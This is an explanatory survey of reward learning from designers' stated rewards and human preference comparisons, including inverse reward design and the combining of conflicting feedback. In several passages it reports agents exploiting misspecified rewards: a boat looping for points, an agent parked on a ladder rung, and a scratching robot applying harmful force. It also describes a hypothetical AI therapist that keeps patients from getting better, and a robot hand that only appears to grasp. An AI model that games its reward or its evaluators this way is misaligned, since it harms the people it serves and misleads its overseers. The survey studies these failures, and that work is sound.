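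For stated rewards, the second recommendation seems safer. Imagining extra options produced an average gain of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and this evidence applies only when the person could have made the best choice. Designers often cannot, as the case of OpenAI's engineers shows. A learner could start with the rewards the designer is known to have tried and rejected, since those at least were available.

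### Whether the person is trying to teach

People behave differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of people and two kinds of robots:

- A *literal human* simply tries to do the task well.
- A *literal robot* infers the reward on the assumption that the human is literal.
- A *pedagogic human* chooses actions that will teach a literal robot the reward.
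- A *pedagogic robot* infers the reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan use "literal" to describe how a robot interprets behaviour, whereas the literal agent in the boat race infers nothing. The IRD agent is a literal robot in their sense because it assumes that the designer chooses a reward to get good behaviour in the design environment, not to reveal information to the robot.

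A robot might know that it may walk on the pavement and want to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore takes this as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking to the other side, the robot has drawn too strong a conclusion.

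Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the reverse one. Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that the two share, such as how accurately the robot infers the reward. Then:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible response to a pedagogic human, so a literal robot can do no better with that human.
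2. The pedagogic human adjusts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best possible response to a literal human, so a pedagogic robot can do no better with that human.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human on any task. The result does not give the size of the difference, which would be small in the boat race. If a teaching designer picks each reward with probability proportional to how strongly it would convince a literal robot of the truth, a request for points on the lagoon course gives "wants score" a posterior of 0.91 under the pedagogic interpretation and 0.89 under the literal one. On the practice course, both interpretations give 0.5 because neither statement would teach a literal robot anything.

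To test the theory on real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles had three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that another person would watch their route and then play a different grid, and that they would also earn a bonus for that person's points. Participants in this second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show that those colours were safe.

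As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers did not.

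Part of the gap came from people who were not really teaching. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the participants who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture did not fully explain the result with real people, so the participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

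A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either alone, but using the mixture did not improve the pedagogic robot's inference of rewards. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even make inference worse. In the example, twice as many people have one preference as the other, but the robot's prior gives the two equal probability. A less accurate model of behaviour offsets the mistaken prior, so correcting only the model makes the robot's conclusions worse.

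All of this evidence comes from people moving through grids. Designers who write rewards may teach more or less deliberately than they did, but the result is a reason not to assume that designers chose their words to help the learner.

### How people design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) most directly tests IRD's central assumption, that stated rewards tend to work in the design environment. In a survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then studied this process in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A designer sets four reward values, one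 for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

The same reward function can produce very different results depending on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They repeated this with different settings for how quickly the agent learned and how much weight it gave to later rewards. The rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A smaller test compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. The highest agreement between any two algorithms was 0.25, and most pairs were close to zero. Training on one reward produced a total of 232,055 under the true measure with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C.

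This is a problem for IRD because the likelihood depends on the behaviour a reward produces. Suppose that a designer tests "score" on the lagoon course with a weak algorithm that never discovers the loop. The designer sees the boat finish, so the learner can't tell from their request whether they want points or a win, and the posterior should stay at 0.5. A learner that predicts the boat's behaviour with a better planner will assume that the designer saw the boat loop and accepted it. The learner needs to know which algorithm the designer used as well as which course.

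Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task. They call the participants experts, although most were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All the participants knew the true measure of success, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus.

The right behaviour was optimal under 83 percent of the submitted rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward worked in the first case, but in the second the best way to earn it was to stay by the water and go hungry. So even in a tiny world with an explicit goal, 53 percent of participants submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least some layouts.

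Participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each and often abandoned good ones. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the participants had adjusted the reward to suit the algorithm and settings they were using. One participant wrote a reward that earned 138,092 with DDQN, then replaced it with one that earned 1,031.

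**Scoring single steps.** The researchers recorded what people said while they worked. Of the participants, 83 percent ranked the four conditions from best to worst and then assigned numbers in that order. Only 30 percent mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that was better than being both. Under this reward, the best thing for the agent to do was drink forever and collect 0.3 at every step.

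The same oversight makes the lagoon loop possible. Someone who scores single moments might reason that hitting a target is better than missing one, without considering that a boat could hit the same three targets repeatedly.

### What this does to the central assumption

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But the results support the general approach more than its formula, the noisy-rational model, which treats errors as independent slips that become rarer as they become more serious. About one in six participants submitted a reward that failed even in the easiest layouts, and the most common cause was a habit of thought that leads many designers to make similar errors, so their errors are not independent. Someone who never adds up the rewards also has no way to notice that an error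 is serious.

IRD could therefore infer the wrong preferences for the drinking agent's designer. It would calculate that the stated reward makes the agent stand at the water, then infer a true reward under which this is good behaviour. That inference would be reasonable if the designer had watched the agent do this and accepted it, but wrong if they had tested only an algorithm that had not yet learned to exploit the reward. Someone who read the four numbers as a ranking of conditions would understand the designer better, but IRD discards the numbers once it has calculated the behaviour.

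A learner's model could include designers who score single steps. Suppose half of all designers think this way and, on the lagoon course, are equally likely to write "score" or "win" regardless of which they want. After a request for points, the posterior probability that the designer wants a score is then 0.71 instead of 0.89. Nobody knows what proportion of real designers think this way, or whether the habit is as common in complex tasks as it was in Hungry Thirsty.

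### Helping designers choose

Later studies have measured how well people recognise a good reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw video clips of 12 runs and a ranking of those runs, which was presented as a domain expert's but was generated by the researchers from the true measure. With only this information, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of participants did no better than chance.

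In another condition, participants also saw an alignment score for each reward. To calculate it, the researchers took pairs of runs and checked whether the reward ranked them in the same order as the expert:

alignment = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs

This formula applies when there are no ties. The score runs from −1 to 1, and participants chose correctly 93 percent of the time with it.

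We can use these percentages to estimate β roughly. If a boat designer who wants to win chose correctly on the lagoon course 65 percent of the time, β would be about 0.06, and the posterior for "wants score" after a request for points would be 0.69. At 93 percent, β would be about 0.26 and the posterior 0.93. The same request from the same person should therefore be stronger evidence if they had a good tool for checking it. This conversion assumes that the person's errors are random, which the previous study gives some reason to doubt.

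*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) describes a second experiment, in which 11 practitioners set the reward themselves. They adjusted eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad between two flags. Everyone could see how their reward scored 15 pairs of clips and which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

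The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that its size is very uncertain. In a group of five, one complete success and four complete failures would produce an average of 20 percent and the reported standard error of 20 points. The work was also slow. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments each with the score and 50 without it. Because training takes too long for a live study, they never saw what an agent would do with their reward, whereas IRD assumes that the designer has watched this behavior.

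An alignment score won't reveal what the designer overlooked if all the clips come from the design environment. On the practice course, the reward "score" ranks finishing above drifting, as would a designer with either preference, so its alignment score is a perfect 1. A designer who wants to win would see an alignment score of −1 only if the clips included the lagoon. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour for this reason, and generated their clips with agents trained on several different rewards.

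### When a program writes the reward

The designer may no longer be a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions, trains an agent on each and revises them based on the results. One of these methods, Eureka, writes eight candidates in each round and keeps the one whose agent scores highest on the benchmark. Rewards produced this way typically outperform those written by people.

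Some of the assumptions in this section are easier to check when a program selects the reward. A log can record every candidate, the environment and the training algorithm, so a learner would not have to guess what the alternatives were or what behaviour each produced. But the program selects rewards by their benchmark score, so its choice is evidence about what a person wants only to the extent that the benchmark measures what that person wants.

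In simulated walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. An agent meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If such a program designed the boat's reward and used points as its benchmark, it would discard any reward that made the boat finish the race on the lagoon course. A learner that mistook the program for a careful designer would take this as strong evidence that somebody wanted the boat to loop.

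## What a person's choices add to what they say

A designer's request for points on the practice course leaves the learner unsure whether the designer wants the score or a win. The learner could look for more evidence in the designer's choices, such as those they make when playing the game or comparing recordings of it. But people often choose something for what it leads to, and a learner that overlooks this can mistake a means for an end.

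*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* opens with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant observes. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

### What a clip leaves out

Researchers often collect choices by showing people two short clips and asking which they prefer. Suppose a designer who wants the boat to win watches two clips from the practice course. In one, the boat collects its 10 points and the clip stops just before the finish line. In the other, the boat drifts, collects 4 points and runs out of time. The designer picks the first clip because the boat is about to win, but the clip doesn't show the win.

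What the learner concludes depends on how it thinks people value clips. There are three main models, and each puts a different quantity into the noisy-rational formula:

- **Partial return** is the reward collected within the clip. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people choose by this.
- **Regret** is the reward lost by not acting in the best possible way. It equals the value of the best play from the clip's starting point, minus the reward in the clip and the value of the best play from where the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret.
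- **Bootstrapped return** is the reward in the clip plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The estimate may be wrong.

With β = 0.2 and equal priors, the models lead to these conclusions when the designer picks the first clip:

| Model the learner assumes | Chance of this choice if the designer wants score | Chance if the designer wants winning | Posterior for "wants score" | Posterior after ten such choices |
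|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Regret | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Bootstrapped return, designer expects the first boat to win | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Bootstrapped return, designer expects neither boat to win | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

A learner that assumes partial return counts only the points scored in the clips, so it becomes almost certain that the designer wants points. The regret model avoids this mistake because it counts the win the boat is about to achieve. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return has to infer both what the designer expects and what they want.

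The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people know how the environment works. Suppose the designer wants to win but wrongly believes that the lagoon is a shortcut to the finish. They compare a clip of the boat turning into the lagoon with one of it staying on the course, and they prefer the lagoon. Both clips end before the boat collects any points. A learner that assumes regret and has an accurate model of the course will assign a probability of 0.89 to "wants score", because turning into the lagoon gives up a win but leads to 30 points. Under the bootstrapped model, the learner can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken belief about where the lagoon leads.

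*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares what a learner with unlimited data can recover under each assumption. The table shows whether the learned reward ranks behaviour as the person would.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
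| By regret | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does well partly because it includes partial return as a special case, in which the person expects nothing further. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that if a reward and a set of estimates together explain all of a person's choices between clips, the reward correctly expresses the person's preferences over the long run. The proof assumes that people judge a clip by imagining how things will continue, and that nothing in a clip permanently changes the future they imagine. These assumptions would fit a boat that keeps starting new races better than one that races only once.

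One test of the idea used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

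Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the person's estimate of the future was then the same for both and cancelled out. For the boat, the learner could show two clips that end just before the finish line, one with 10 points and the other with 4. A designer who wants score would pick the 10-point clip 77 percent of the time, while one who wants to win would have no preference, whatever they expected to happen next.

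### When the agent can repeat the means

Mistaking a means for an end does the most harm when the agent can repeat the means more easily than it can reach the end. "Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends" shows this with a three-state example. The agent starts in a waiting state, which gives no reward and which it has a small chance ε of leaving at each step. From there it moves to a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. It can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely or go on to a goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the waiting state.

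Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01, so the agent waits 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learner mistakenly values the stepping stone at +1 because people like to see the agent there. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

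The paper defines this kind of mistake, which it calls *conflation*, as learning a mixture of a state's reward and its *value*, the reward a person can expect from that state onwards:

learned reward = (1 − m) × reward + m × value

The formula ignores differences of scale and zero point. By the first theorem, even a slight conflation m leads to the worst result in this example if M is large enough and ε small enough. By the second, conflation can arise when people choose by bootstrapped return while the learner assumes they choose by partial return. If each clip shows a single step, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With ε = 0.01, the agent would then stay on the stepping stone for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value.

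The boat race has the same structure if the designer wants the boat to win. The boat can cross the finish line only once per race, but the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing. If the learner assigns the targets the value of the win that usually follows them, the boat will keep circling to hit them and never win.

Something similar happened in 2018 when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between transcripts. Patients often begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute and build up to longer periods. A therapist that earned reward for each short success might never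 move patients on to longer ones, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

The theorems about the worst result apply only to the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. Some mistakes of this kind are also less harmful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied the case where people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The learner then recovers each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still acts optimally, because no route can earn more than zero and only the best actions avoid a loss.

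This may explain why methods that assume partial return often work well even though the assumption fits people poorly. But the learned advantages are only estimates. If one lap of the lagoon were estimated at +0.1, the boat would gain by circling until the race ended. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the highest total the agent can collect on a loop back to its starting state. They recommend that the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step, without adding up the estimates over time.

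### How people compare clips

In the 2023 study that introduced the regret model, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays for each move. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants, each between two clips of the game. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

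The regret model fitted the choices better than partial return did, with a prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the probability assigned to the choice a person actually made was typically 57 percent under the regret model, 54 percent under partial return and 50 percent under guessing, so neither model was much good at predicting individual choices. The regret model still produced near-optimal driving more often from small sets of choices, although both models did so from large ones. Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of clips to help the partial-return model, which led to driving worse than random without them.

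Partial return cannot distinguish some very different rewards. If every step earns 2 more than before, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so a person's choice between them stays the same. But a van that earns 1 per step instead of losing 1 has a reason never to reach its destination, and a boat with such a reward would avoid the finish line. Regret can distinguish these rewards, because changing the best way to act also changes which clips have the least regret.

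The delivery game favoured the regret model in one respect, because the researchers had taught participants the game's rules and rewards. In other settings, people may have different ideas about what will follow a clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only for a car that never slips. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning in a similar way, by imagining where it will lead.

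Researchers can also try to make people's choices fit the model that the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** Displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved people's choices significantly towards the corresponding model. There were about 40 people in each group. This would be impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward.
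- **Training.** Teaching people to calculate either quantity also had a significant effect, with 10 people in each group. When people applied their training to a new game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret was tiring.
- **Rewording the question.** Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes made a significant difference.

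The learned rewards mostly improved as well, except when people were trained to use partial return. That training made the learned reward worse, even though people's choices fitted the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model cannot distinguish some rewards. Training people to behave as the learner assumes cannot help if that behaviour lacks the information needed to tell those rewards apart.

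The learner also needs to know which question the designer answered. A designer who wants to win should have no preference between the two practice-course clips when someone asks about immediate outcomes, but should prefer the first when someone asks about good decisions.

### When words and choices conflict

The designer might ask for a win on the lagoon course but circle the lagoon whenever they play. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a similar conflict. Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and keep giving in to temptation.

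How well people's words and choices agree can depend on how researchers measure them. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. Specific comments were more informative, and people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

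The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods, as in Ratner and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method. This can fail badly if one likelihood comes from a wrong model of the person.

Suppose the learner sets β to 1 and gives a prior of one in a thousand to a third possibility, that the designer cares about neither points nor winning. The designer asks for a win on the lagoon course and then loops. Someone who wants points would ask for a win about twice in a billion times. Someone who wants to win would loop about once in 22,000 times. Someone who doesn't care would do each half the time, so the combined likelihood is 0.25. After multiplying the likelihoods by the priors, the learner is 92 percent sure that the designer doesn't care, even though the request and the looping each suggest a strong preference.

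With β = 0.2, the same possibility would receive only 0.4 percent. The more the learner trusts each source, the more likely it is to settle on an explanation that neither source supports. A better model of the person would solve the problem, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a perfect one. They want the learner to become less certain when its sources conflict.

### Combining two rewards into a range

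Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), starts with one reward from each source and produces a probability distribution over possible true rewards. They expect an agent to use this distribution to act, to choose questions and to avoid closing off options that it may need later. They want it to have four properties, or desiderata:

1. **It allows for separate errors in each weight.** The distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. For the boat, that adds a designer with weights of 1 on points and 10 on winning, who wants both, and one with weights of 0 and 0, who wants neither.
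2. **It includes intermediate trade-offs.** If one source suggests that Alice cares mainly about cost and the other that she cares mainly about time, the distribution should include every balance in between.
3. **It is informative about good behaviour.** If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. **It is balanced.** The behaviour that each source recommends should come up about equally often.

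MIRD draws each sample from the distribution in three steps:

1. It picks a random share between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of runs in the training environment, using the first reward for that share of the runs and the second reward for the rest.
3. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one person with one reward had produced all the runs. The reward it infers is the sample.

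On the lagoon course, a share of 0.3 for "wants score" would produce about 30 percent loops and 70 percent finishes. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 would choose in these proportions if finishing were worth about 0.85 more than looping, so MIRD would infer a reward with roughly that difference. A share above 0.5 would produce a reward that favours looping, while a share below 0.3 would produce one that favours finishing more strongly.

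MIRD works with behaviour, so the scale of the original rewards has little effect on it. If the value of a win rises from 10 to 40, an agent that averages the two rewards finishes instead of looping, but MIRD's simulated runs would not change.

The method also comes with a worst-case guarantee. Let R(w) be the true reward that the agent earns in the training environment by pursuing w, and let w₁ and w₂ be the two original rewards. Then:

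lowest R(w) for any sampled w = the lower of R(w₁) and R(w₂)

Each sampled reward produces a mixture of the feature totals from the two original rewards. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, its value for the mixture must lie between its values for the two originals. For example, if the designer wants to win, pursuing any sampled reward on the lagoon course earns an average true reward between 0 and 10. This guarantee assumes that the agent plans with the same degree of randomness as the model. It doesn't help if both original rewards lead to bad behavior, and it doesn't extend to new environments.

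### Being informative and being robust

No method can fully satisfy all four desiderata, because an agent that trusts its sources where they agree has less protection if both are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also propose MIRD-IF, where "IF" stands for "independent features". It simulates runs under all the mix-and-match rewards in the first desideratum, not just the two original ones.

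Informativeness can be strong, medium or weak. The strong version applies to each feature separately, so if both rewards lead a robot to use soap, every reward in the distribution should too. The medium version applies only when both rewards lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only when all the mix-and-match rewards lead to the same behaviour.

| Method | Informative | Allows separate errors | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
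|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Medium | No | No | No |
| Bell curve around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal chances for all mix-and-match rewards | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their flight example shows why intermediate trade-offs matter. Alice tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has usually booked cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The assistant can choose among four flights:

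| Flight | Value by her words | Value by her past choices | Value by the average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Averaging the weights gives −5 for both dollars and hours, so the assistant books the $2 flight without showing doubt. That flight isn't the best choice under either source's weights, and if Alice meant what she said, it is 29 units worse for her than the $9 one.

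Suppose the assistant instead considers every blend of the two rewards equally likely. The $1 flight then has a 13 percent chance of being best, the $2 flight 46 percent, the $6 flight 22 percent and the $9 flight 19 percent. If the assistant had to book immediately, it would still choose the $2 flight, because the blends average to the same weights. But it can now calculate that learning Alice's exact trade-off would be worth about 5.6 units, so it has a reason to ask her first.

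Plain MIRD handles this case badly because it would infer that Alice likes expensive, long flights. With equal shares, half its simulated bookings are for the $1 flight and half are for the $9 flight. A linear reward can make those two flights tie and beat the others only if it gives equal positive weights to dollars and hours. MIRD-IF also simulates bookings with equal negative weights, which select the $2 flight.

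Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough, which it can then make into cake or avocado toast. It cannot undo any of these steps. The agent considers how much each action would reduce what it could later achieve under the possible rewards, and pauses if the loss is too great.

In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the second gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible, since neither reward would have led the agent to make pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, which left pasta possible, because both 3s might be errors, in which case pasta would be best. Each result satisfies a different one of the researchers' desiderata. Which is better depends on whether the sources are likely to be wrong in this way, and that can't be determined from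 the rewards alone.

In another test, both rewards favoured cake, one of them only weakly. Every method led the agent to make a cake except the bell curve, which left about a 22 percent chance that the person disliked cake. The last test combined a reward of 1 for toast with a reward for cake that ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the rewards always led the agent to make toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent was the least likely to choose toast just because its reward was larger, but it sometimes did nothing, because the inferred reward could make dough look undesirable.

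The experiments did not test whether the distributions lead to better questions, which was one of the main reasons for wanting them. MIRD also has to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for every sample, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect to require too much computation in realistic environments. More recent methods can handle larger problems but approach conflict differently. *MAVRL* (2026) trains neural networks to combine several kinds of feedback, each with its own likelihood model, and learns these models together with the reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows each source to follow a distorted version of the true reward, but limits the total distortion over time.

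## What the evidence cannot settle

Combining several sources of evidence can correct their errors when each source is wrong in a different way. But some uncertainty about the true reward would remain even with unlimited requests, choices and ratings.

### Goals and mistakes

A player who circles the lagoon in every race may want points and play well, or want to win and play badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could distinguish such players by their behavior, even if it already knew what each would do in every situation.

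They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the result:

planner(reward) = behaviour

For any reward whatsoever, some planner makes this equation true. Each row of the table fully explains a player who always loops:

| What the player wants | How the player plans |
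|---|---|
| Points | Takes the best route |
| A win | Takes the worst route |
| As few points as possible | Takes the worst route |
| Nothing | Loops out of habit |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Takes whichever action pays most at once |

Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so the learner doesn't need to know the scale. If the learner can't tell from the practice course whether a skilled player wants points or a win, it can find out by watching that player on the lagoon course. But if it doesn't know the planner, it can't tell on any course.

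The agent can't fully hedge against this either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). If every reward is possible, then however the agent acts, its regret under some reward would be at least half the largest regret any behaviour could have.

When many explanations fit the same data, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that this doesn't help:

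1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. "The player wants nothing and loops out of habit" requires only a description of the behaviour and a little extra code. It is about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code. "Wants points and takes the best route" is therefore about as simple as "wants as few points as possible and takes the worst route".

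They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include the size of each human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this, but the third step doesn't depend on it. Even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be about equally simple. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol.

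The noisy-rational model has the same problem. It depends on exp(β × value), which doesn't change if β and the value both change sign, so someone who seeks points with β = 0.2 behaves exactly like someone who avoids points with β = −0.2. If the learner considered 0.2 and −0.2 equally likely, a request for points on the lagoon course would have a likelihood of 0.5 under both "wants score" and "wants winning", and the posterior would stay at 50:50. The learner in the running example reached 0.89 only because it assumed that people tend to choose what they want.

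Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a belief about what people want, or what counts as reasoning well, that a learner cannot get from observation alone. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a learner given a small set of them could infer the rest from data.

They illustrate one possible source with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have decided from his manner that he is ahead. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would still have to assume that the parts of the algorithm mean what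 they appear to mean. Similarly, a learner could check whether a boat player watches the points counter or the other boats, if it assumed that people watch what they care about.

Assuming that designers choose stated rewards better than chance seems mild, and it rules out the most perverse explanations. But it doesn't distinguish a player who wants points from one who wants to win and thinks the lagoon is a shortcut. To tell them apart, the learner needs to know what the player believes.

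*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyses how much a learner could infer from this knowledge. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. A learner that knew about this mistake could take the approval as evidence that people wanted the ball grasped.

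Suppose that an evaluator who wants the boat to win rates two runs. The first is an ordinary finish, which they rate at 10. The second is a loop, but they wrongly believe that the boat will collect its 30 points and then win, so they rate it at 10 as well. A learner that took the ratings at face value would conclude that looping is as good as finishing. If it knew the evaluator's belief, it could write *a* for the weight on points and *b* for the weight on winning, and solve two equations:

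10a + b = 10 (the finish)

30a + b = 10 (the loop, as the evaluator imagines it)

The only solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, so the evaluator's mistake helps reveal what they want. With only the first equation, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would fit equally well, as would many mixtures. Lang and Forré characterise this remaining ambiguity in general. It disappears when the model of the evaluator is *complete*, which is the case if the combinations of features the evaluator believes they have seen linearly span all those that can occur.

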